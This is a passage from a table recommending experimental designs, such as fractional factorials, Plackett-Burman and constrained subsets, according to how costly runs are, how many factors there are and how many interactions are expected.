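| Expensive | up to 5 | several two-way | 16 runs at resolution V |
| Expensive | 6 to 8 | a few two-way | 16 runs at resolution IV, with money kept back for follow-up runs |
| Expensive | 9 to 11 | very few | 12-run Plackett-Burman design, with a fold-over before anyone acts on the results |
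| Expensive | 6 or more | many | Fewer settings, until a resolution V design is affordable |
| Any | some combinations impossible | any | Dependent settings merged into one with more levels, then the row that fits |
| Cheap | a fixed number on at once | any | All permitted combinations, or a random sample of them if there are too many |
| Expensive | a fixed number on at once | very few | A subset that balances how often components and pairs appear |
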